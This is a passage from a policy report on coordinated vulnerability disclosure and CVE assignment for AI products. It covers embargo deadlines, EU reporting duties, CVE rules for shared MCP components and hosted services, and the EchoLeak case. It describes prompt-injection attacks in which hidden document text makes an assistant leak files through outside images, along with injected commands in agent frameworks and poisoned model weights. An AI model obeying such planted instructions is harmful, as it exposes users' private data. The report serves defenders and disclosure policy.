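If Example Office Software confirms the leak and is a CNA for its own products, it reserves a CVE ID. The ID gives both sides a common name for the vulnerability in their drafts, but it has no public record yet. OpenAI often reserves an ID as soon as it has confirmed a problem and begun work on it. Under rule 4.3.3, the CNA must give the ID to the person who reported the vulnerability. The rules require a "timely" answer to a request for an ID, but they don't set a limit in hours for a private vulnerability.

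A CNA must not assign a CVE ID to a vulnerability that nobody intends to publish (4.2.5), and it must reject an assigned ID if the vulnerability never becomes public (4.2.4). If the supplier isn't a CNA or declines to assign an ID, the coordinator may be able to assign one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides for this in cases that CERT/CC coordinates.

While engineers work on the fix, the supplier should update the researcher regularly and, in CISA's view, let them test it before release. This test matters a great deal for AI products because the quickest fix is often a filter for the wording in the report, and a different wording then gets through. The researcher should try variations of the wording, and CISA advises developers to look for other examples of the same class of vulnerability. Example Office Software blocks images from outside servers, which closes this route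 however an attacker words the document.

A vendor's plan to fix the shared cause of many vulnerabilities can delay researchers who want to publish individual ones. In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a general fix for attacks that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. This makes sense if many of the bypasses exploit the same design flaw. But Anthropic also asks researchers not to publish without its written confirmation, so a researcher whose report is closed as a duplicate may have to wait for the general fix without knowing when it will be ready.

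A supplier may also stop replying once it has the details. The researcher can warn it of the planned publication date, turn to a coordinator, or do both. The CVE rules don't require the supplier's consent for publication.

### Publication

The supplier and researcher next agree on a date when the update should be ready. The supplier drafts the advisory and the CVE Record, and the researcher checks the description and the credit. On the agreed date, the supplier releases the update and publishes the advisory and the record.

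Under rule 4.5.1, a CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of making the ID public and must do so within 72. If it misses the 72-hour limit, its Root may direct a CNA of last resort to publish instead and may transfer ownership of the record. If the researcher or a journalist reveals the ID first, the CNA should publish within 72 hours of finding out, but this deadline is only a recommendation. The record then passes from the CVE list to the NVD.

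If a flaw becomes public before it has an ID, Rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, a 72-hour right of first refusal. If that CNA declines or doesn't reply, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. An ID should therefore exist within about six days of the request, provided the Root hears of the refusal at once and agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability.

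The rule works only if someone requests an ID and everyone agrees which CNA to ask. The CVE Program's Board minutes for November 2025 describe cases in which several CNAs each said another should assign the ID while attackers were exploiting the vulnerability. A working group responded with an experimental channel called "Dibs", where CNAs with broad scopes agree on who will assign an ID to a prominent public vulnerability. Dibs had handled more than ten cases by that November.

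### Embargoes set by finders and coordinators

An independent researcher can choose any embargo, but organisations that report many vulnerabilities usually publish a policy. CERT/CC is unusual because it mostly handles other people's findings. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the November 2026 change to the terms of Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used products for unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) apply when those companies find flaws in other suppliers' software. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the IDs for Context7 and MoviePilot, has its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

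| Finder or coordinator | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attacks have begun; later if a standard has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Attacks have begun; details are already public; the supplier asks for publication |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 7 days if attacks have begun |
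| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | 7 days if attacks have begun; 14 extra days on request if the supplier is making progress |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | Usually waits for the supplier's consent |
| VulnCheck | 120 days to fix the flaw or publish an advisory | May tell its own customers earlier |

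If the researcher had reported the leaking assistant to CERT/CC on 15 September, the normal publication date would have been 30 October. Under Project Zero's terms, the supplier would have had until 14 December.

Under Project Zero's previous policy, a supplier that fixed a vulnerability within 90 days got 30 more days for customers to install the update. The team now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. A quick fix doesn't bring publication forward unless the supplier asks. During the embargo, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the supplier, the product and the deadline, but not the vulnerability. For example, it lists a report about macOS Frameworks that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

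OpenAI's policy is much less predictable, because the company may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the supplier doesn't respond, or if it thinks the supplier has not been diligent enough. A maintainer who receives a report therefore can't tell how much time is left before publication. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer five-stage plan for flaws found by AI lets maintainers decide who learns about them first.

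### The EU's reporting deadlines

An embargo can't stop a supplier from having to tell the authorities about an attack. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products with digital elements sold in the EU. The duty also covers severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these deadlines:

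- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation or incident
- a notification with general information and an initial assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available (for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification)

The manufacturer sends all of this through one online platform, which was running by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer is based. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. Open-source stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) have the same duty to the extent that they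 take part in developing a product.

A researcher's private report doesn't by itself start the 24-hour reporting period. Under the Act, as quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. The researcher's test doesn't meet that definition because the researcher is not malicious and used their own test account. But if Example Office Software's logs show that a stranger's document sent a real customer's contract to an outside server, the 24 hours begin, even if the embargo has months left.

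That evidence may be hard to find in an AI product, because each step of an attack like this one looks like ordinary use. A supplier that keeps few logs might never become aware of the attack, and so might never have to report it.

The embargo can continue after the authorities are told, because telling them doesn't make the vulnerability public. But more people then know about it, and CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. In exceptional circumstances, the Act allows the first national team to delay informing the others.

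The Act and the CVE rules both set 72-hour deadlines, which are easy to confuse. The EU deadline starts when the manufacturer learns of exploitation, and it applies even if the vulnerability has no CVE ID. The CVE Program's deadline for a record starts when an ID becomes public. The rest of the Act takes effect in December 2027.

### What the dates in real records show

The table gives dates from six records that GCVE republishes, all from 2026. The "public" column shows the date, if any, that the CNA entered for the vulnerability's first publication.

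| Product | ID reserved | Public | Record published | Days from reservation to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 23 September | Not given | 13 October | 20 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | 24 August | Not given | 25 August | 1 |
| Microsoft Edge for iOS | 4 August | 28 August | 28 August | 24 |
| Eclipse Theia (prompt templates) | 22 May | Not given | 18 June | 27 |
| MoviePilot | 21 August | 12 October | 15 October | 55 |
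| Context7 | 17 August | 5 March | 18 August | 1 |

The last column doesn't show how long each supplier took to fix the flaw, because it counts from the date the ID was reserved, not the date the flaw was reported. Some CNAs reserve an ID when they confirm a vulnerability, others just before they publish, and a CNA can also reserve a batch in advance. Amazon's figure is one day, but it almost certainly took longer than that to receive, fix and publish the Strands flaw. GitLab's 20 days don't measure coordination with an outsider, because one of its own employees found the flaw.

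The Context7 flaw was public for 166 days before its CVE Record appeared, and during that time a customer relying only on CVE data got no warning. VulnCheck published the record less than a day after reserving the ID, so nearly all of the delay came before that. It isn't clear from the dates who was responsible. Perhaps nobody requested an ID until August, or someone asked a CNA that didn't act. If a researcher had requested an ID on 5 March and the CNAs and Root had followed the present rules, the researcher could have had one by about 11 March.

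MoviePilot's record came three days after the flaw became public, but it doesn't show whether VulnCheck missed the 72-hour limit. The gap would be 73 hours and 24 minutes if the midnight time in VulnCheck's record were exact, but that time is probably a placeholder. The limit is also binding only if VulnCheck itself made the ID public.

CNAs could make such comparisons much easier by entering the dates of the report, the confirmation and the fix in the record format's optional `timeline` field. None of these six records includes that field.

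### Terms that restrict testing or publication

Before any embargo begins, a researcher may already have agreed not to publish. Bug bounties usually require researchers to accept the supplier's terms, which can forbid publication until the supplier permits it. If the bounty's submission form is also the only way to request a CVE ID, the supplier could use those terms to keep a vulnerability out of the CVE Program indefinitely.

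Under rule 3.2.4.2, new in version 4.2.0, a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict the activities needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that doesn't do so effectively waives its right of first refusal. The researcher can then go to another CNA, or assign the ID directly if they are a CNA with a suitable scope.

A permanent non-disclosure agreement clearly falls under this rule. A ban on publication until the supplier agrees probably does too, because it lets the supplier block the record indefinitely. It is less clear whether a 45-day embargo does, since it only delays publication. OpenAI, a CNA, asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, which seems compatible with the rule because it is only a request.

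The CVE Program can take away a CNA's priority, but it can't release a researcher from a contract. Someone who accepted a bounty's terms and then got a CVE ID elsewhere might still lose the reward or their account, or be sued and lose, so it is safer to read the terms before submitting the report. CISA advises suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements, and to check that any outside bounty platform they use doesn't impose them.

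Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish in its bounty terms, but asks them to wait for written confirmation. When Anthropic reports a flaw to another supplier, it sets a deadline after which it can publish without that supplier's agreement. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to publish other suppliers' flaws without their consent. Both companies would make their policies fairer by promising outside researchers a date after which they may publish.

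### Safe harbour

Testing without permission can break the law as well as a contract. A *safe harbour* is a supplier's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy in good faith. In CISA's sample wording, the supplier also treats the research as authorised and promises to make this known if a third party takes legal action. Authorisation matters because laws against hacking generally depend on whether the system's owner allowed the access.

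Suppliers set conditions for researchers who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, requires them to comply with all applicable laws, decides at its sole discretion whether they acted in good faith, and excludes anyone who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure. A researcher who gives notice of a publication date should therefore word it carefully, so that the supplier does not mistake the deadline for extortion.

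AI products make it harder to know what a safe harbour covers. The policy may authorise attacks on the application while the general terms of service forbid getting around the model's safeguards, and a prompt injection test can do both at once. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its bounty policy and OpenAI excludes them from its CVE policy, although both accept reports about model safety through other channels. Piao and colleagues found that few companies mention AI risks at all, which suggests that many researchers have to guess what is covered. If the policy is unclear, they should ask in writing before testing.

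A safe harbour also can't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department tells federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the evidence shows good-faith research, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. This internal guidance gives researchers no enforceable right. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that a clause to reform the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act was under consideration in September 2026.

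### Arguments for shorter and longer embargoes

The main argument for shorter embargoes is that vulnerabilities no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders increasingly discover the same vulnerability, because what one model can find, another probably can too. It adds that models can now help write fixes. Silvanovich likewise argues that attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than they did a year ago. Neither gives a rate of rediscovery, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is better than 45 or 60. The argument seems especially strong for hidden-text attacks, because an attacker can try them on an assistant without reading any code.

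Publishing a fix also reveals more than it used to, because attackers can use models to quickly work out the vulnerability from the patch. Silvanovich treats the time this takes as zero, which is why Project Zero dropped the 30 days it had allowed for installing updates. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. With the leaking assistant, a competent attacker could learn most of what they need from an update that blocks outside images. Withholding the exact document would mainly hinder people who can only copy an existing attack.

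The suppliers that Project Zero consulted warned that suddenly shortening its embargo would expose users to unfixed vulnerabilities. They also feared that engineers would fix the problems with the tightest deadlines before more serious ones, and that some companies would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the embargo in stages. CERT/CC considers even 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process based on people and trust.

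Volunteer maintainers have the strongest case for more time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been recent, and Anthropic may not know of every patch, so the figure doesn't measure how many maintainers missed a deadline. It does suggest that finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. Anthropic has also left some serious vulnerabilities unpublished past its own 90-day limit and is now giving those maintainers another 30 days.

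Finders disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives suppliers less time for the most severe vulnerabilities. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much harm an attack does, but not how likely attackers are to discover the flaw. That is true, but when engineers can't fix everything at once, they have good reason to fix the more harmful flaws first. Project Zero can more easily ignore severity when setting deadlines because it reports only serious vulnerabilities.

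Deadlines that depend on a fix are particularly awkward for AI because people may not agree on what counts as one. Silvanovich writes that this was already hard to decide for conventional software, especially code that suppliers don't ship to users, and that Project Zero no longer lets the answer affect publication. Example Office Software could block outside images within days but might need months to retrain and test the model. The researcher could reasonably agree to publish once the image block reaches customers, but the advisory would then need to warn them that the model may still follow hidden instructions.

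## Shared components and hosted services

Assigning a CVE ID to the fictional leak in Example Assistant was easy because one company supplied the product and customers fixed the flaw by installing an update. Many AI products share components with other products, so one mistake can affect dozens of suppliers, who then have to work out which of them assigns the CVE ID. Other products run only on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Customers then have nothing to install, and the supplier has little reason to publish anything.

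### How many IDs a shared flaw gets

Suppose Example Assistant displays its answers with an open-source library that loads images from any server, and nine other assistants use the same library. Under rule 4.2.13 of the CVE Program's Operational Rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code must share one CVE ID. Once the maintainer fixes the library, each of the ten suppliers can release an update that includes the fixed version, and should cite the library's ID in its advisory. A CNA must not treat such an update as a new vulnerability (4.1.11). If the ten suppliers each wrote their own image code and made the same mistake, each product should get its own ID.

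Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. A specification describes how programs should behave, and two products can follow the same one without sharing any code. The number of CVE IDs depends on whether the functionality or specification can be used securely. If it can, each supplier that used it insecurely made its own mistake, so every known vulnerable implementation must get its own ID. If it can't, the functionality or specification itself is at fault, and a single ID must cover the problem.

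| What the products share | Number of IDs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | One | Products that include PyTorch 2.5.1, with its flaw in loading model files |
| Only the same type of mistake | One per product | Assistants whose suppliers each wrote code that loads outside images |
| A specification with a secure way to use it | One per known vulnerable implementation | Programs that skip a check the specification recommends |
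| A specification with no secure way to use it | One | A protocol that requires every program to send passwords unencrypted |

A CNA that can't tell whether products share code, or whether a secure way exists, should assign separate IDs. But if it can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign only one ID (rule 4.2.12).

None of these rules mentions models, but rule 4.2.14 fits a model that many applications use. Suppose Example Assistant and several competitors send their requests to the same model, which can't reliably tell instructions from content. NVIDIA would say there is a secure way to use the model, because an application can limit what it reads and where its output goes. Each application that leaks files would then need its own ID. Someone who believes no application can contain the model would instead support a single ID for the model. CNAs should assign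 separate IDs when they are unsure, so in doubtful cases each affected application would get its own.

Every product that includes a copy of the same poisoned weights has the same backdoor. Those products would share one CVE ID under rule 4.2.13, if the CNA accepts that weights are a kind of code.

### A security check that two MCP products lacked

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI models to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. An AI application contains an MCP *client*, which sends requests to an MCP *server*, a program that gives access to a resource such as a database or calendar. Developers can build both with software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code for a particular programming language.

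An MCP server often runs on the user's computer, where outsiders can't normally reach it. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to the server. The server can block the attack by checking the headers that give each request's origin and intended host.

MCP's documentation recommends that servers check where requests come from. NVD's *CVE-2026-11624 Detail* describes a server product that, before version 0.25.0, gave users no way to check the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-42559 Detail* describes the same kind of flaw in MCP's official Rust SDK, which did not check the host header before version 1.4.0.

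Separate IDs were right here because developers could implement the protocol securely and its documentation warned them about the attack. Products built with the old Rust SDK don't need further IDs, since they contain the SDK's code. But their users may not realise that the SDK's record concerns them, because they would have to know which SDK and version the supplier used.

Google assigned the ID for the server product, reserving it on 8 June 2026 and publishing the record five days later, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) shows. Version 0.25.0 lets users list the hosts they allow, but by default existing installations work as before and display a warning when the server starts. A customer who installs the update and changes nothing else may therefore still be exposed, even though a scanner that compares version numbers would report the server as fixed.

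### One ID for MCP, or one for each product?

The right number of CVE IDs is less clear for a flaw involving *stdio*, the standard channels through which programs on one computer exchange text. To use an MCP server over stdio, the client starts the server by running a command from the client's configuration. An attacker who can change that configuration can make the client run a different command.

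OX Security argues in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that this is a vulnerability in MCP itself, and that every developer who uses Anthropic's SDKs inherits it. The company found products whose web pages let strangers change the configuration without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection was enough, without any action by the user.

OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected".

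OX Security then reported the problem to individual projects in more than 30 disclosures and announced ten CVE IDs. Its table lists ten products but only nine different IDs, because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. Two products can share an ID if they share the vulnerable code. But OX Security says the attack requires a login on Bisheng and not on Jaaz, so a typing error seems more likely.

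Rule 4.2.14 fits the ten products better than rule 4.2.13, even though they all use MCP. The SDK's code for starting a program works as its designers intended, and the flaw is that the products let an outsider choose the program. Under rule 4.2.14, the number of IDs depends on whether developers can use stdio securely.

OX Security's own advice suggests that products can use the protocol securely. The company advises developers to keep outside input away from the configuration, or to let it select only from trusted commands set in advance. It also lists three of the ten products as patched, although the protocol hasn't changed. If those patches work, there is a secure way to use the protocol, so the rule requires an ID for each known vulnerable product.

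OX Security replies that 200,000 developers can't realistically be expected to check their input correctly, and that one change to the SDKs would protect them all. This is a good argument for a safer SDK, but the test in rule 4.2.14 is whether a secure way to use the SDKs exists, not whether most developers will find it. OX Security might have a stronger case under rule 4.1.3, by which a default that enables direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability. The SDKs' maintainers could answer that the default is harmless until a product exposes it to strangers.

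A single change to the SDK might not protect everyone. VentureBeat's technical argument for Anthropic's position is that filtering commands would either break stdio or let attackers hide the harmful part one layer further down. The flaw in Upsonic, one of the ten products, gives this some support. Upsonic allowed only listed commands, but attackers could bypass the list by adding arguments to npm and npx, which install and run JavaScript packages. A list in the SDK would have to cover arguments as well.

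The Model Context Protocol's security policy only partly supports Anthropic's position. It treats a client and a server connected by stdio as trusting each other, since a server already running on the computer can execute code there anyway. The project doesn't count it as a vulnerability if one can only crash or block the other. But in OX Security's cases, an outside attacker chooses which program the client starts.

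Separate IDs are more useful to administrators. Someone who runs LiteLLM, one of the patched products, can look up its record and install the fix, whereas a single record for MCP would need a long, constantly changing product list. But nine IDs don't help the rest of the more than 200 open-source projects that OX Security believes are affected. Some of their developers would have noticed a record for the SDK they use. CNAs can reduce this problem by explaining the common cause in each record and linking to the others, as rule 4.1.14 recommends. OX Security's estimate of the scale deserves some caution because the company sells a product that detects this pattern in code.

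### Overlapping CNAs

More than one CNA may be entitled to assign the IDs a flaw needs. If Example Office Software is a CNA and discovers that its leak comes from someone else's library, it must notify the library's supplier and, if the supplier is also a CNA, let the supplier assign first (4.2.16.6). If the supplier isn't a CNA, another CNA with a suitable scope can assign the ID, but should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier (4.3.2).

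CNAs with overlapping scopes should settle the matter among themselves. If they can't, the lowest-level body that supervises all of them (a Root, a Top-Level Root or the Council of Roots) must decide. CNAs should also ask researchers whether they have already requested an ID elsewhere. Since August 2026, rule 4.2.16.9 has also recommended that CNAs coordinate with other appropriate CNAs before assigning an ID to a vulnerability that is already public. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 3 September 2025, board members expected the "Dibs" trial to lead to rule changes, and this rule appears to be one of them.

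MCP's maintainers have their own procedure for flaws that affect several SDKs. The maintainers who receive a report check whether the other official SDKs have the same problem, so that they can all release fixes and advisories together. Otherwise attackers could learn from the first advisory what to look for in the remaining SDKs. If the specification is the cause, they involve its maintainers too. GitHub assigns the CVE IDs. Because the SDKs are written in different languages, a shared mistake will usually need a separate ID for each affected SDK, unless there was no secure way to follow the specification.

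The same Board minutes describe a planned pilot that could help customers of products with shared components. Suppliers would be able to add to a component's record whether the flaw affects their own products. Microsoft, for instance, could state whether a flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, affects its products. Similarly, the supplier of an AI assistant could explain in a PyTorch record that its product never loads model files from outside. The planners wanted to avoid surprising a component's maintainers with other companies' statements in their records.

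### CERT/CC's AI cases

A flaw in a shared component may involve more suppliers than one researcher can contact, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC is especially useful. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers concluded in 2023 that AI needed its own response team. The resulting AI Security Incident Response Team set out to define how organisations should respond to incidents in AI and machine-learning systems and to coordinate their responses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* covers the early lessons that Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented at the RSA security conference in 2024.

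CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a more recent vulnerability in a shared framework for building agents that carry out tasks without supervision. Hostile text in a chat or in outside content could make an agent run the attacker's commands. CERT/CC published the note on 2 March 2026 even though the supplier had provided neither a patch nor a statement.

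Publishing the note alerted attackers as well as users to the flaw. But developers who had built products on MS-Agent had no fix to wait for and no statement from the supplier to rely on. Once they knew about the flaw, they could switch off the tool that runs commands or run it in an isolated environment. Their customers depended on them to do so, because a customer may not know which framework an agent uses.

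CERT/CC also receives reports through FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws in AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI response team then review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators concerned. This suits researchers who know that a product leaks data but can't tell whether the model, framework or application is responsible.

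### When a hosted service needs an ID

Suppose now that Example Assistant runs entirely on its supplier's servers and customers use it in a browser. The supplier can fix the leak for every customer at once by blocking outside images. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that, under a 2019 CVE rule, a flaw in a cloud service could get an ID only if customers or peers had to act to resolve it. The leak would not have qualified because the supplier could fix it alone.

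Under Rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should now publicly disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the CNA or supplier needs to act or assess the risk. A leak of confidential contracts probably meets the first condition. It may also meet the second because, although the supplier can stop future leaks alone, customers could need to find out whether an attacker took anything before the fix, and only they know which contracts mattered.

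Rule 4.2.2.1, the general rule on assigning IDs, covers vulnerabilities that are public or soon will be, so a supplier could avoid it by fixing a flaw without disclosing it. Rule 4.2.2.2 addresses this by also recommending that the supplier publish in the more serious cases. It doesn't define "significant harm", however, and rule 4.4 leaves that to the CNA's judgement.

### OpenAI's policy

Under a policy dated 20 November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as an application that people install on their own computers. It generally doesn't assign them for server-side issues. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, which excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add another layer of defence. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or false statements by models, and it applies only to vulnerabilities found outside OpenAI's standard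 internal security processes.

If the hosted version of Example Assistant belonged to OpenAI, a researcher could report the leak under this policy because leaks compromise data confidentiality. OpenAI would investigate the flaw, fix it and agree on a disclosure timeline with the researcher. The flaw would probably not get a CVE ID, even if it could have exposed every customer's contracts.

That result conflicts with rule 4.2.2.2, but OpenAI doesn't break the rule because it is only a recommendation. Rule 4.2.3 is binding, and it prohibits basing the decision on the type of technology alone, including for cloud services. OpenAI could answer that it excludes these cases because customers have nothing to do, not because the software runs on servers. That answer is weaker because customers sometimes have to assess past risks. The word "generally" allows OpenAI to make exceptions for serious cases,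 and it needs to make them to follow the recommendation.

Excluding flaws found internally is also hard to reconcile with rule 4.2.2.2, under which potential harm matters regardless of who employs the finder. GitLab published CVE-2026-96893 even though one of its own employees had found the flaw.

Once the flaw is public, a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI can also turn to a Root, which can have another CNA assign the ID. A CNA's published refusal to assign is sufficient grounds for this, but it is debatable whether a statement qualified by "generally" counts as a refusal. Asking OpenAI first would settle the question within 72 hours.

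### EchoLeak and Microsoft's practice

In June 2024, Microsoft decided to issue CVE IDs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, whether or not customers need to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) bases this decision on the word "or" in the new rule and encourages other CNAs to consider how the rule affects their products.

A year later, Microsoft applied the policy to a flaw much like the one in Example Assistant. The security company Aim Security had found that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a user's private data. SecurityWeek reported that the attack, called EchoLeak, needed no interaction from the victim. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen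 products. Those products all combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft had first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected applications, which failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many possible routes. Although Microsoft could deliver the fix to everyone at once, the whole process took nearly five months, which Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind.

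Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025, rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The table summarises the CVE Record as reproduced by GCVE (2025).

| Field | Content of CVE-2025-32711 |
|---|---|
| Dates | Reserved 9 April 2025; published 11 June 2025 |
| Description | AI command injection in M365 Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network |
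| Affected product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, version "-" |
| Problem type | CWE-74, a broad entry for injection |
| Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score | 9.3 (critical) |
| NVD's CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 (high) |
| CISA's SSVC ratings | No known exploitation; automatable; total technical impact |
| Tag | `exclusively-hosted-service` |

The scores differ by 1.8 points because Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, while NVD disagreed on both points. The wider scope accounts for 1.1 points of the difference and the altered data for 0.7. If Microsoft issued IDs for cloud flaws only when NVD rated them critical, EchoLeak would not have received one.

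A customer who wanted to know whether the flaw had exposed their data would learn little from this record. Microsoft didn't state when the exposure began or ended, or whether it had looked for signs of an attack. The version field contains only a dash, which is understandable for a service without version numbers, but Microsoft could have given dates instead. The record still lists Copilot as affected, with no fixed version. It also doesn't credit Aim Security, although the CVE Program later added a link to the company's page.

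Microsoft has continued to assign CVE IDs to flaws in hosted services. *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (Security Point Break, 2026) reported that the company published eight critical cloud advisories in one day in May 2026, five of them with the maximum CVSS score of 10. Microsoft's policy follows rule 4.2.2.2 more closely than OpenAI's does, but Microsoft commits to assigning IDs only for critical flaws. If a less severe flaw exposed a few customers' files, those customers could still need to assess the risk.

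### What the hosted-service tag means

Under rule 5.1.11.1, a CNA must use the tag `exclusively-hosted-service` when every known product in the record exists only as a fully hosted service. If the vulnerability also affects products that customers run themselves, the CNA must not use the tag. GitLab, for example, offers its platform both as a service and as software that customers install, so a flaw in both versions wouldn't get the tag.

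The tag is a less obvious fit for Copilot, which appears inside office programs that people install, but it seems reasonable because Microsoft listed only Copilot and repaired it on its own servers. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105 (GCVE-0-2026-41105)* (2026) shows that Microsoft also used the tag for a 2026 flaw in the notification system of Azure Monitor, a cloud monitoring service.

Microsoft wrote in 2024 that it would use the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag to show that customers don't need to act, but the rule for applying the tag doesn't depend on whether they do. If a flaw in a hosted assistant exposed passwords, the record would need the tag even though customers had to change them. An installed application that updates itself can't have the tag, even though its users may not need to do anything. A security team that hides all tagged records would therefore miss some that require work. Microsoft's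 own update guide avoids this problem with a separate column for whether customers need to act.

### The arguments for and against recording server-side flaws

Leonov, who writes about vulnerability management, questions the use of a CVE ID when, for example, the supplier of an online customer database has already corrected a flaw for everyone. A security team has nothing to install or scan for, but it still has to read the record or pay for a tool that recognises the tag. Microsoft concedes that not all customers want to spend time on these records, so it lets them filter the records out.

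Publishing CVE Records can also make a supplier look less secure. Someone who compares CVE counts could conclude that Microsoft's hosted products are less secure than OpenAI's, when the difference may come entirely from the companies' publication policies. A supplier that expects customers to make this comparison has a reason not to publish.

The main argument for publishing is that a fix doesn't undo a leak. If someone had stolen client documents from a law firm that used Copilot in the spring of 2025, the firm might have had to tell those clients, but it couldn't investigate a flaw it didn't know about. Publication also helps other suppliers, who can learn from similar leaks in earlier products only if somebody describes them.

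A blog post or advisory could do much of this without a CVE ID. The ID adds a name that journalists, customers and response teams can share, and a record that stays on a public list even if the supplier removes its own page. An ID seems worth the extra reading when a flaw could have exposed customers' data, but not for every small error that a supplier fixes on its servers. The record would have to contain more than EchoLeak's does, because customers need the dates of the exposure, the supplier's findings about exploitation, and any logs they can check themselves.

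### A hosted model inside another company's product

The two problems can occur together. Suppose Example Assistant is again a program that customers install, and another company hosts the model behind it. The host is a CNA with a policy like OpenAI's. It changes the model, which then obeys hidden instructions far more often. A month later, after Example Office Software reports the problem, the host reverses the change.

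Example Office Software had to let the model's supplier assign an ID first, and the supplier declined because the flaw was on its servers. If Example Office Software could have used the model securely, for instance by blocking outside images, its own product was also vulnerable and it can assign an ID for that vulnerability. If it had taken every reasonable precaution, only the model's supplier was at fault, and Example Office Software would have to ask a CNA of last resort to assign the ID and publish the record. A record that lists only the model would need the hosted-service tag, so customers who filter out tagged records might never learn that the assistant on their computers had been leaking for a month.

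## What the NIST profile asks organisations to do

NIST wrote the Profile for any organisation that builds, buys or uses generative AI. The CVE Program's rules, by contrast, apply to CNAs, so they are little help to a law firm that wants to know which model its AI assistant depends on, or what to do if that model's supplier publishes nothing. Most of the Profile's advice on disclosure concerns incidents, and it mentions CVE only twice.

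### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

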